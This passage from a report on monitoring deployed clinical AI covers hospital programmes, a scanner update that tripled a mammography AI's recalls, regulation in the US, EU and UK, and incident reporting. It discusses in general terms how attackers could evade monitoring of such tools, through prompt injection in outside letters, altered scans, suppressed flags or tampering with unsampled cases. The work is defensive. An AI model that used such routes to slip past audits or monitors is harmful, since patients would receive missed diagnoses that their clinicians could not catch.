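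UCSF collects doctors' comments on the notes and is building language models to pick out the critical safety problems among them. It also found that progress notes had grown by about 5%, from an average of 5,683 characters to 5,961. Length is easy to measure, but it would not have revealed the error in the tacrolimus note, because a correct version would have been almost as long. Finding the error required a reader who knew about the decision. If no such person reads the note, Lee points out, the error can spread to the patient's problem list, and the next AI summary may treat it as confirmed history.

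UCSF chose its measures by asking a panel to rate each one for importance and feasibility. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* reports that a measure needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility to go forward. The feasibility threshold is a sensible way to avoid plans that nobody can carry out, but it could also exclude a check for manipulation that the panel considered important.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's framework, which divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. Integrity checks cover downtime, errors and unintended effects of other IT changes. Performance checks test whether a system is still accurate as care changes, and impact checks test whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. A speaker quoted in European Medical Journal's *Ethical AI in Radiology* recommends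 a similar division.

The most useful part of the Stanford framework may be that each plan specifies who must act when a measure changes and what they should do. Lee complains that hospitals otherwise end up with "dashboards no one has staff to act on". Keyes and colleagues offer the framework as a template for other hospitals. Its use at Stanford shows that a large hospital can adopt it, but not how many faults it catches. According to a secondhand summary by OwnYourAI, Stanford has written plans for 12 systems and expanded one of them, a language-model tool that screens inpatients for hospice care, after reviewing its first results.

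Unilabs, a European diagnostics company, monitors AI on a larger scale. *How to monitor AI in radiology*, published by the AI vendor deepc, reports that the team of Geraldine Dean, Unilabs' AI clinical lead, has 15 active AI tools in seven countries and more than 1,000 users. These figures don't show the programme's results. Unlike a single hospital, a programme that large can compare sites that use the same tool. If positive findings rise at only one site, the cause is more likely to be local.

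### A scanner update that tripled the AI's recalls

None of these programmes has published a clear case of a tool that kept running while its answers got worse, but researchers studying breast screening in north-east Scotland have. They ran a commercial AI program on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019, so it had no effect on care. The program scored each examination between 0 and 1 and recommended recalling the woman for more tests if the score exceeded a threshold.

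The manufacturer's original threshold would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with 5.0% in the actual service, so the manufacturer calculated a new threshold from local data. The recall rate looked reasonable at first, but it jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines. The researchers found from the image headers that each jump coincided with an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

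| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The AI had not changed. The update probably changed the images' appearance in a way that raised the AI's scores without causing problems for the radiologists. Because the machines received the update at different times, a sudden change in the patients is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

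If the AI had been making decisions, the rise in its recall rate from about 11% to 30% would have meant recalling roughly 190 more women in every 1,000. Only about eight in 1,000 had a cancer that screening detected, so nearly all the extra recalls would have been false alarms. The researchers solved the problem by using a separate threshold for each software version, which brought the overall recall rate down to 13.0%. With these thresholds, the AI would have flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected.

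Monitoring the recall rate would have revealed this fault quickly. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, a test needs only about 30 examinations to distinguish a recall rate of 11% from one of 30%. Checking the model file would not have revealed the fault, because the file had not changed. Rerunning stored benchmark examinations like those in PACS-AI would not have revealed it either, because they would have come from before the update.

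A similar problem has since appeared in a live test of Google's mammography AI, which ran on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites without influencing care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a shift in the data and concludes that the threshold needed recalibration. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* now has an appendix on the effects of AI software and scanner updates.

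### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

In Scotland, the radiologists' steady recall rate helped show that the fault lay with the AI's response to the images. Hospitals would lose that comparison if an AI reported normal X-rays on its own. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers autonomous reporting as a way to reduce delays in the UK. UK law doesn't currently allow it, because a human must sign the report.

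Hospitals usually look for errors by comparing the AI's answer with the radiologist's report. This was also the most common method among the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025). Without that report, a missed tumour might go undetected until the patient became ill, and somebody would then have to trace the error back to the X-ray. Nash and colleagues doubt that hospitals could rely on reports of harm, because staff seldom file them for medical devices. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has classified as normal.

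The invented hospital takes 4,000 X-rays a month, and 200 of the patients have the disease. Nash and colleagues cite autonomous tools with a sensitivity above 99% that correctly clear between 28% and 67% of normal X-rays. At this hospital, a tool with a sensitivity of 99% that cleared half of the normal X-rays would issue 1,902 normal reports a month, two of them wrong. Auditing 10% of those reports would take a radiologist about four and a half hours a month at Mainz's speed without the pre-filled template.

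| | Wrong "normal" reports a month | Average number found by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool working as expected | 2 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity falls to 90% | 20 | 2 |
| An attacker hides disease in two more patients | 4 | 0.4 |

The audit would probably reveal the fall in sensitivity within two or three months. It would have only a 19% chance of including either of the attacker's patients in a given month, and it would find ordinary misses just as often. A radiologist who read every X-ray would have a chance to correct the report for each of those patients.

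The hospital should draw the sample of X-rays after the AI has given its answer, using software that the AI's supplier doesn't control. Otherwise, someone might predict which X-rays radiologists will check and tamper only with the others. The hospital should also put the sampled X-rays into the radiologists' ordinary worklist without marking them, so that they don't expect a normal image. Nash and colleagues already recommend giving radiologists some normal X-rays to maintain their judgement of what normal looks like, so the same images could serve both purposes.

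### Which signals an attack could have triggered

None of these accounts reports an attack on a deployed tool. The programmes mostly monitor for breakdowns, drift and poor usability, but manipulation could also affect several of the signals they track.

| Programme | Did it look for manipulation? | Did it report any? | Signals an attack could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | No check described | No | Run counts, alerts for unfamiliar scanner tags, unusual user activity |
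| PACS-AI | No check described, though it logs inputs, outputs and access | No | Rejected jobs, negative ratings, failed benchmark examinations |
| UCSF | Not among the aims Yazdany lists | No | Doctors' comments about wrong notes |
| Stanford | Not among the framework's three stated aims | No | Runtime errors, unexpected effects of an IT change, falling performance |
| Unilabs | Not established | Not established | A difference between sites that use the same tool |
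| Scottish mammography study | No | No | A jump in the AI's recall rate |

Counting runs would reveal only a large attack. Mayo's nerve-fibre tool processes an average of 29 scans a week, and if someone diverted two of them, the drop would be well within ordinary variation. A forged tag would set off the alert for new scanners only if the attacker used a value that Mayo had never seen.

Signals that concern one patient are more promising. PACS-AI displays a reason whenever a model doesn't run, so a doctor waiting for a particular result can ask why it is missing. Doctors at UCSF can report a single wrong sentence. But both depend on somebody looking at the output. In Montreal, clinicians consulted the AI in roughly 110 procedures a month after six months of use, while the platform processed about 260 angiograms a month. Nobody would complain about an altered result that nobody opened, though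 it would probably do no harm either.

Even after an alarm, staff might not recognise an attack. At Mayo, the team asked why a new user was responding to so many body-composition results and found an innocent mistake, but someone with a stolen account could have produced the same peak. If a prompt injection changed "stop" to "continue" in a UCSF note, the doctor would report it as an ordinary scribe error. In Scotland, the software version in the image headers gave the researchers an explanation for the jump that they could check. A similar jump without a recorded update would call for a security investigation, so hospitals need a reliable record of authorised changes to compare with their alarms.

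### Why these records don't give a detection rate

To calculate a detection rate, a hospital has to know how many faults it missed as well as how many it found. Mayo found from its weekly counts that two tools had stopped running. Its records would look the same if these were the only such faults, which would make the detection rate 100%, or if it had missed 18 others, which would make the rate 10%.

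Statisticians sometimes estimate an unknown total by comparing two independent searches. If each search finds ten faults but only two appear in both, there are probably many more that neither found. This method doesn't work for Mayo's weekly email and its control charts, because both use the same run counts and will tend to miss the same faults. It would be even less reliable if an attacker were deliberately avoiding both.

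Planted cases, such as synthetic patients, let a hospital measure its detection rate because it knows how many faults they contain. If Mayo's staff found 18 of 20 planted changes to series descriptions, the detection rate for such changes would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The hospital would need other planted cases to learn how often it detects altered images or false notes.

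Dolin and colleagues are right that hospitals should know their monitors' error rates, and for a control chart hospitals can calculate some of these without planting test cases. But the calculation assumes that someone acts on the alarm. Planted cases also test whether that happens, since the email may arrive while the only person who understands it is on holiday, or a specialist may close the ticket as another unexplained crash.

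The same gap makes the absence of reported attacks hard to interpret. A programme that detects 5% of attacks would have about a 60% chance of missing all of ten independent attacks (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

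## What rules require and what hospitals say they do

Planted cases would let a hospital measure how often it detects manipulation, but regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom don't appear to require them. Most legal duties fall on manufacturers, who must keep their devices safe after selling them. Hospitals do much of the practical work, because they hold the scans, reports and patient records.

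Regulators are also relying more on monitoring. Harvey (2026) writes in the trade magazine article *Sharp focus* that all three jurisdictions spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from the approval process into real-world use. He thinks patients could benefit, but only if somebody enforces and funds the monitoring.

### United States: firmer rules for security than for performance

The FDA's main advice on managing an AI device over its lifetime, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". An earlier FDA list of priorities put the final version in the second tier. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency has now made it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The draft covers performance monitoring, and its security section lists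 data poisoning and altered inputs among the threats manufacturers should consider. Like other FDA guidance, the final version won't be binding.

Security duties are set by statute in Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to devices whose software can connect to the internet. According to Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, manufacturers' main duties are to watch for vulnerabilities, give outsiders a way to report them, issue patches and list the software components in each device. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance issued on 3 February, explains what to include in an application. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a minor revision to match new rules on quality management. The security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber reports that an application can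 be put on hold if it lacks information the statute requires. It also says the guidance recommends threat modelling, in which a manufacturer works out who might attack a device and how.

These duties help most against flaws in ordinary software, such as a library vulnerability that lets an intruder in. The faint pattern that fooled seven pathology models does not exploit such a flaw, so a manufacturer could patch every known vulnerability and still sell a model that the pattern would fool.

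Decision support that doesn't count as a device falls outside both sets of duties, although Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* says this exemption never covers software for analysing medical images. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* predicts that the FDA's January 2026 changes will let more AI decision support reach clinicians without FDA review. A hospital using such a tool would have to write any monitoring or security duties into its contract with the supplier.

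### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring afterwards

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for manufacturers. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA paper contains 26 questions. Comments were due by 19 October.

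The paper would rank devices by what they do and by the harm a wrong output could cause. The law firm Covington (2026) describes this framework as central to the FDA's approach. According to a summary on Mondaq (2026), the range runs from devices that provide information, such as a risk score, to devices that act without supervision. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if a clinician supervised both equally closely.

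Neither scale measures how easily someone could manipulate the device. Two assistants that give the same kind of advice would rank equally, even if one reads only laboratory results and the other also reads letters from outside the hospital, which could contain a prompt injection.

Before approval, a device would be tested on benchmarks. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in clinical conditions, for example by running it without letting it affect care. These tests would cover the finished device, not just the underlying language model. This is a step towards system-level testing, but it leaves out the hospital's own permissions, records and staff.

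The most important proposal the FDA is considering is to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks from time to time and have clinicians review samples of real use. National Law Review points out that manufacturers would also need to know when another company changes the model inside their device.

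There is a good argument for this exchange, because nobody can test every question patients might ask, and a test of today's model may reveal little about next year's. But monitoring finds a problem only after patients have met it. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, one in 500 is dangerous, and clinicians review 100 at random each month. They would take five months on average to see a dangerous one, and by then patients would have received about 100 dangerous answers. A test of 1,500 similar answers before approval would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

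Monitoring is an even poorer substitute for adversarial testing. Benchmark questions contain no hidden instructions, so a device could pass them every month while somebody was sending it false letters. The clinicians' sample would probably not include the few patients an attacker had targeted. The FDA could reasonably accept more uncertainty about everyday accuracy and still require adversarial tests before approval.

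### The ECRI contract

The FDA is also paying for an independent evaluation of AI devices already in use. ECRI, a nonprofit, announced the contract on 3 December 2026. It will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of data on how AI devices perform there, and test some devices in its own laboratory. It will publish the results in a web tool with dashboards. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after that, the analysis will finish in spring 2028 at the earliest. If hospitals supply existing records, it could finish sooner.

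The stated purpose is to identify performance problems before they harm patients. The announcement doesn't mention attacks, manipulation or cybersecurity. ECRI could include altered scans in its laboratory tests, but it hasn't announced plans to.

Combining data from many hospitals would help detect widespread attacks but could hide an attack on a single hospital. With perfect ground truth, the invented hospital needed 35 months to detect an attacker who suppressed the tool's flags for 1% of diseased patients. If a corrupted update had the same effect at 20 such hospitals, their combined data would reveal it in less than two months. If the attacker targeted only one of the 20, the combined data would dilute the effect so much that detection would take more than 50 years. ECRI would therefore need to examine each hospital's data separately as well as the total.

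A public dashboard would also show attackers which measures hospitals track. The independent data seem worth that risk, provided hospitals keep their alarm limits and audit samples private.

In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, raises two issues that bear directly on containing an attack. He asks who in a hospital has the authority to intervene when a device fails. He also doubts that requiring a clinician to review AI-read X-rays offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often reviewers catch serious errors.

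### European Union: a duty to detect attacks, from 2028

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to requiring what a hospital under attack would need. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust to errors and faults, and secure against people who try to change how they behave, throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail.

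Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the manufacturer to monitor the system after sale by collecting data from hospitals or other sources and checking that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Since those requirements include Article 15, the manufacturer should be monitoring security as well as accuracy. Article 26 gives hospitals a smaller duty. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions for monitoring the system and tell the manufacturer about risks and serious incidents.

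Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because EU device law already requires reports of deaths and serious harm to health. If an altered scan led to a patient's death, the manufacturer would report it under device law.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must follow device law, which requires surveillance after sale and information security but doesn't mention data poisoning.

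The AI Act also sets no minimum detection rate. A manufacturer might claim to comply by using a detector that recognises familiar alterations, even if an attacker who knows about the detector could easily evade it. Technical standards could close this gap by requiring tests against such attackers.

### United Kingdom: four steps for hospitals

UK hospitals have more detailed instructions. *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, guidance from the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), describes monitoring as legally required. The developer is legally responsible for finding and fixing failures, and NHS organisations must help. NHS organisations should monitor continuously for drift, assess the effect of each update and report concerns to the developer and the regulator. The MHRA also warns them not to assume that the developer will be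 fully liable if a patient is harmed, because the law on this is unsettled.

The Royal College of Radiologists published more practical advice in March 2026. The college recommends that each department name a person responsible for monitoring and then follow four steps.

1. Make an inventory of AI devices. Since October 2024, the law has required a register of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. It must include the company, the product, the current version and the years of installation.
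2. Decide what to monitor. The college suggests people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether it receives every relevant image and returns results promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate).
3. Collect data. Departments should compare the AI's output with pathology results or patient outcomes where possible, and otherwise with radiologists' reports or later scans.
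4. Act on problems. Staff should report incidents, discuss errors at regular meetings and ask the supplier why performance has changed.

The inventory would help investigators tell an authorised change from an unauthorised one, but it isn't detailed enough. The Scottish mammography study needed the date of each scanner's software update. The law requires the inventory to record only the year, and only for the AI's version, not the scanner's software.

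The college also gives a model audit for an AI tool that detects a collapsed lung. The department first runs the tool without showing its results to clinicians, which provides a baseline that the AI hasn't influenced. It then repeats the audit in routine use. In the simpler version, staff review every X-ray that the AI flagged. This shows how often the flags are correct, but it would miss any X-ray whose flag an attacker had suppressed. The fuller version uses software to compare the AI's findings with all the radiology reports, so it would find a suppressed flag if the radiologist had reported the collapsed lung. If the radiologist had missed it too, the audit would count the case as a correct negative.

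The college's example of an alarm is a rise in disagreement between the AI and radiologists from 3% to 8%. An audit would need about 100 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If an attacker changed the AI's answer in only one case in 100, raising disagreement from 3% to 4%, the audit would need about 2,000 cases.

None of the four steps deals with deliberate attack. The college's long list of questions for suppliers covers accuracy, updates, bias and incidents, but not whether the supplier has tested the device against manipulation. The guidance also excludes language-model tools, including the assistants most exposed to prompt injection.

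Further changes are likely. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that, at a conference in October 2026, UK and US regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI. Harvey expects companies to face conditional authorisation, under which a device can reach patients while its manufacturer is still collecting evidence. A UK scheme of this kind would raise the same problem as the FDA's proposed exchange.

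### Performance and security belong to different people

| | Who must monitor performance | Who must protect the device against attack | Must anyone show that monitoring detects an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturers, but the FDA's main advice on AI is a draft | Makers of internet-connected devices | Apparently not |
| European Union | Manufacturers, with help from hospitals | Manufacturers, with specific duties for AI from August 2028 | They will need measures to detect attacks "where appropriate", but the Act sets no detection rate |
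| United Kingdom | Manufacturers, with NHS organisations monitoring locally | Manufacturers; NHS buyers also check suppliers' security | Apparently not |

In the US, the FDA puts most of its advice on performance in one document and most of its advice on security in another. In the UK, NHS organisations check a product's security mainly when they buy it, using separate criteria that have included a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into the software). The radiologists' college recommends monitoring by clinicians, medical physicists, engineers, and IT and information governance staff, but doesn't mention security specialists.

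Dividing the work makes sense, because few radiologists can investigate a network intrusion and few security analysts can tell whether a lung has collapsed. But an attack may give each group only part of the evidence. Suppose somebody uses a supplier's account to raise the threshold above which a tool reports a finding. The radiologists see fewer findings and suspect drift. The security team sees a login from a legitimate account and has no reason to connect it with missed disease.

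When a model drifts, the college advises contacting the supplier, which may recalibrate or retrain it. If tampering caused the drift, recalibration might restore normal results while leaving the attacker's access in place, and it could overwrite settings that investigators need. If no authorised update explains the problem, the person responsible for monitoring should save the images, settings and logs and call the security team before anyone changes the model.

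### What 16 radiologists said

Most of these rules assume that somebody has the time and the data to monitor. Jamie Chow and colleagues asked radiologists whether this was true. Between April and June 2024, Chow interviewed 16 of them, ten in Europe and six in the US, for 30 to 60 minutes each. The team had invited 36 with experience of AI or an interest in it; three declined and 17 didn't reply. Chow sorted the answers into themes, and no second researcher checked his interpretation. He worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants professionally.

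Ten of the 16 participants were not monitoring AI, but many of their projects were still being evaluated and hadn't entered routine use. Those participants mostly described how they had tested a tool before deployment. The result still fits a larger 2022 European survey cited by Chow and colleagues, in which 58.4% of 185 respondents weren't comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologists'.

The most common method was to compare the AI's results on past cases with the radiologists' reports. One American participant used language-processing software to extract the diagnoses from reports. Others doubted that such software was accurate enough, since reports are often ambiguous and a mistake by the software could look like a mistake by the AI. At one hospital, radiologists added a standard code to each chest X-ray report, which made comparison easier but gave them another task.

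Some hospitals gave radiologists a button to record whether they agreed with the AI. One participant objected that people tend to click when they see an error but not when the result is normal. The same bias affected the doctors' ratings in Montreal. Several participants said it was hard to get everyone to record even the errors.

Lack of time and staff was the most common complaint. Some radiologists had hours set aside for AI projects, while one had done the work without pay or recognition. At the Mainz reading speed without a template, rereading 100 cases would take about two and a half hours. A hospital that did this every three months for each of ten tools would spend about 100 hours a year, which is manageable as part of someone's job but a lot to expect from a volunteer. Investigating disagreements would take more time.

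Participants generally thought that hospitals and suppliers should share responsibility, and several thought hospitals should bear most of it because they owe patients a duty of care. One said suppliers shouldn't "mark their own homework". Another had received no advice on monitoring from the supplier and had no way to send it feedback. Hospitals' privacy rules could stop suppliers from seeing the data they needed. Two participants thought suppliers should compensate hospitals for performance data, for example with a discount or paid research time.

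One radiologist pointed out that nobody had defined an "AI adverse event", so staff didn't know what to report. An attack would be even harder to report, because staff would first have to recognise that the wrong result was deliberate.

The participants in Chow and colleagues' interviews, all radiologists, did not routinely mention security as something to measure. The researchers take this as a reason to involve people from other professions. The omission is weak evidence that hospitals ignore security, because the interview guide had no question about it and a hospital's security team might have given very different answers.

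### Few tested methods to choose from

Even a hospital with enough staff would have trouble finding a proven method for monitoring clinical AI. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) searched four databases in late 2023, along with regulators' websites and the references of relevant papers. They screened 13,329 unique records and kept the 39 sources that described a specific measure or statistical method for repeated monitoring.

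About a third of the 39 sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third simulations. Only nine reported that the method had been tested or used in clinical practice. The search found just one official guideline on specific methods, and it seemed to assume that hospitals could easily get ground truth.

There was also little evidence for the methods themselves. Measures of accuracy, such as sensitivity and positive predictive value, appeared in 27 sources, but few explained why they were chosen. Andersen and colleagues suspect that tradition influenced the choice more than evidence did. Some sources proposed ways to monitor a model when the ground truth is late or missing. One proposal was to track how many new patients resemble those for whom the model had often been wrong, which requires no new ground truth. Most of the specialised methods appeared in only one source,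 so no independent team had confirmed that they worked.

The review sorts the methods into 13 types, including checks on inputs, outputs, uncertainty and fairness. Detecting deliberate manipulation isn't among them. Its search terms covered monitoring and quality but not attacks, so the review may have missed relevant security research. A hospital searching for monitoring methods in the same way would probably miss it too.

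The review's evidence is now three years old, and researchers have since reported on some of the larger hospital programmes and experiments. Its finding on guidance is also partly out of date in the UK, where the radiologists' college now offers a worked example of an audit, though that audit still relies mainly on radiologists' reports for ground truth.

### What hospitals' own accounts can't establish

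A radiologist who says her department audits its AI every month may be describing the plan, unaware that some audits were missed. The 20 radiologists who declined Chow's invitation or didn't reply may monitor less than those who took part, or they may have been too busy with monitoring to take part.

Researchers could check such accounts by asking for the last three audits, with their dates, the number of cases and what the staff did about any problems. They could also separately ask a radiologist and a security analyst at the same hospital who would investigate a sudden drop in the number of findings the AI reports. If each named the other, the hospital would learn, without testing any software, that neither expected to investigate.

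Neither method would show how often a hospital detects manipulation. ECRI is well placed to find out, because it will already be testing devices in its laboratory and working with a group of hospitals. It could ask those hospitals to run the same set of planted cases, then publish how many they detected and how long they took.

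## What incident reports show about real attacks

As of early December 2026, no public source appears to confirm that anyone has deliberately manipulated a diagnostic AI system in patient care, so there is also no confirmed case of monitoring catching such an attack.

The search behind this statement was limited. A news search on 4 December 2026 for tampering with hospital AI returned privacy cases instead. For example, ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that a US healthcare organisation blocked a decision-support tool because a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. Stempniak's *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* describes a similar problem at Weill Cornell Medicine. The search did not directly cover the records of the FDA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the OECD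 or the AI Incident Database. Studies of the FDA's records on AI devices include data only up to August 2024. A later attack could be in a database without anybody having written about it.

### What the records contain

Most security records describe weaknesses that somebody could exploit. In *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, Menon (2026) examined the 18 cybersecurity communications the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. They covered pacemakers, insulin pumps, patient monitors and other equipment, and none was specifically about a diagnostic AI tool. Menon calls the flaws "breaches", but the FDA had no reports of injuries or deaths from them. That is only partly reassuring, because an attack through one of the flaws, in GE Healthcare's monitoring equipment, could have looked like normal network traffic to hospital staff.

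Manufacturers' recalls can also concern weaknesses. *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) reports a flaw in how a server connected to the scanners checks who is logging in. *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* (Iversen, 2026) concerns an image viewer that could expose users' passwords. The altered CT scans of 2019 and the South Korean prompt injections also belong in this category, because researchers carried them out without affecting anyone's care.

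Ordinary cyberattacks on hospitals, by contrast, are common and affect patients. The review *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* reports that 55% of recent attacks interfered with hospitals' networks and services, and 18% with systems needed for medical care. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable. Ransomware that shut down an image archive would presumably also stop any AI that relies on it, but no public report seems to confirm an AI outage of this kind.

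The remaining records mostly concern accidental errors. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Many of the glucose monitor reports resulted from users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

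In another case, a hospital patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software. The error was discovered because of the patient's symptoms, and an attack could easily be discovered the same way.

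### How a demonstration became an incident

Incident databases often mix these categories. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury. Its incident monitor applied this label to the South Korean study, which involved only simulated patients. The AI-generated explanation for the label describes the harm as "not hypothetical but demonstrated through experimental attacks". The monitor's "hazard" label, which covers potential harm, would have fitted better. OECD's *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* likewise labels the Doctronic pilot an incident, on the basis of safety concerns alone.

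The AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts submissions from anyone, holds a copy of Korea JoongAng Daily's article on the same study. Counting such articles as events would exaggerate the total. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the archive had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four reports per incident.

The paper *Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US* describes CISA's advisories as reports on attacks, but the advisories it analyses describe vulnerabilities. A reader who took that description literally would conclude that attacks on medical devices were well documented.

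A stricter definition, on the other hand, can leave out near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD and the EU AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has already happened, and that no widely used system collects near misses involving AI. A register of harm would omit an altered scan that a radiologist or a monitor caught in time, so it would record only monitoring's failures.

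### How an attack would get into a register

If somebody suppresses an AI tool's warning about a collapsed lung, several things have to happen before the event appears in a public register as an attack.

Siontis, Ren and colleagues argue in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that doctors can notice subtle failures that automated monitoring misses. They give no measurements, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A hospital that relied only on automated alarms might miss many problems, though cloud services are very different from radiology.

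An attack is recorded only if the person who notices the error also suspects interference. If the doctor takes a missed lung finding for an ordinary error and corrects the report, the attack will not appear in any register.

Investigators need logs that show what the tool received, which version ran, what it output and who changed its settings. They also need to retrieve these logs in time. In the FAMOS study, the second trust's monitoring data had expired before the researchers extracted them.

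The investigators must also be able to reproduce the error, which they could do by running the archived X-ray through the same version of the model with the same settings. If the model now reports the collapsed lung, something probably went wrong between the archive and the radiologist's screen. If it misses the collapse again, the image may have been altered, or the model may be bad at such cases. To find out which, they would need the scanner's original copy of the image. A language model would be harder to investigate because it can give different answers to the same input.

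Finally, somebody has to file a report on a form that has a category for the cause, and use that category correctly. The FDA's database of adverse events has had suitable categories for years. In *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012) searched it for events from January 2000 to November 2011. They found no reports under "unauthorized access to computer system" and four under "computer system security problem". Three of the four concerned worn or loose orthopaedic implants, and the fourth concerned a wheelchair and had no description.

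*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) lists 42 root causes for device recalls, none of which is deliberate interference. Of the 162 AI device recalls it covers, 68 were attributed to software design, and manufacturers were still investigating another 37. The FDA also gave software design as the cause of the GE HealthCare scanner recall. That is accurate, because the security problem was a design flaw, but it means that a search of recalls by root cause would miss even the known security problems.

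International guidance from February 2026 could help. IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical device regulators, advises people reporting incidents to include at least one code from each group of terms and says the codes may change during an investigation. A hospital could first report a wrong output and, if it kept investigating, later add that somebody had tampered with the device.

Together, these five obstacles could keep most attacks out of the register. If an attack had a 50% chance of getting past each one, only one attack in 32 would be recorded, and the register would have a 53% chance of still being empty after 20 independent attacks. If the chance were 80% at each obstacle, about a third of attacks would be recorded, and the chance of an empty register after 20 attacks would be less than 0.1%. Nobody has measured the real chances for attacks on clinical AI.

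### How many device reports are late or missing

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how well the reporting system works for medical devices in general. They studied more than 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers had 30 days to report an event after learning of it.

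| Time to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

According to BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, manufacturers filed over 1.2 million reports late, a figure that evidently includes the reports with unusable dates. About 600,000 were definitely late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports, so the rate for a typical AI company could be much lower or higher.

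Reports on AI devices also lack basic details. Babic and colleagues found that all 943 omitted the event's location and 32% omitted its date, compared with 21.9% of reports on devices in general. Without a date and a location, investigators can't easily match a wrong result to a network intrusion.

Lateness and gaps can be measured only in reports that somebody filed. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of healthcare workers and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but they suggest that fewer than half of the workers who encounter such events ever report one.

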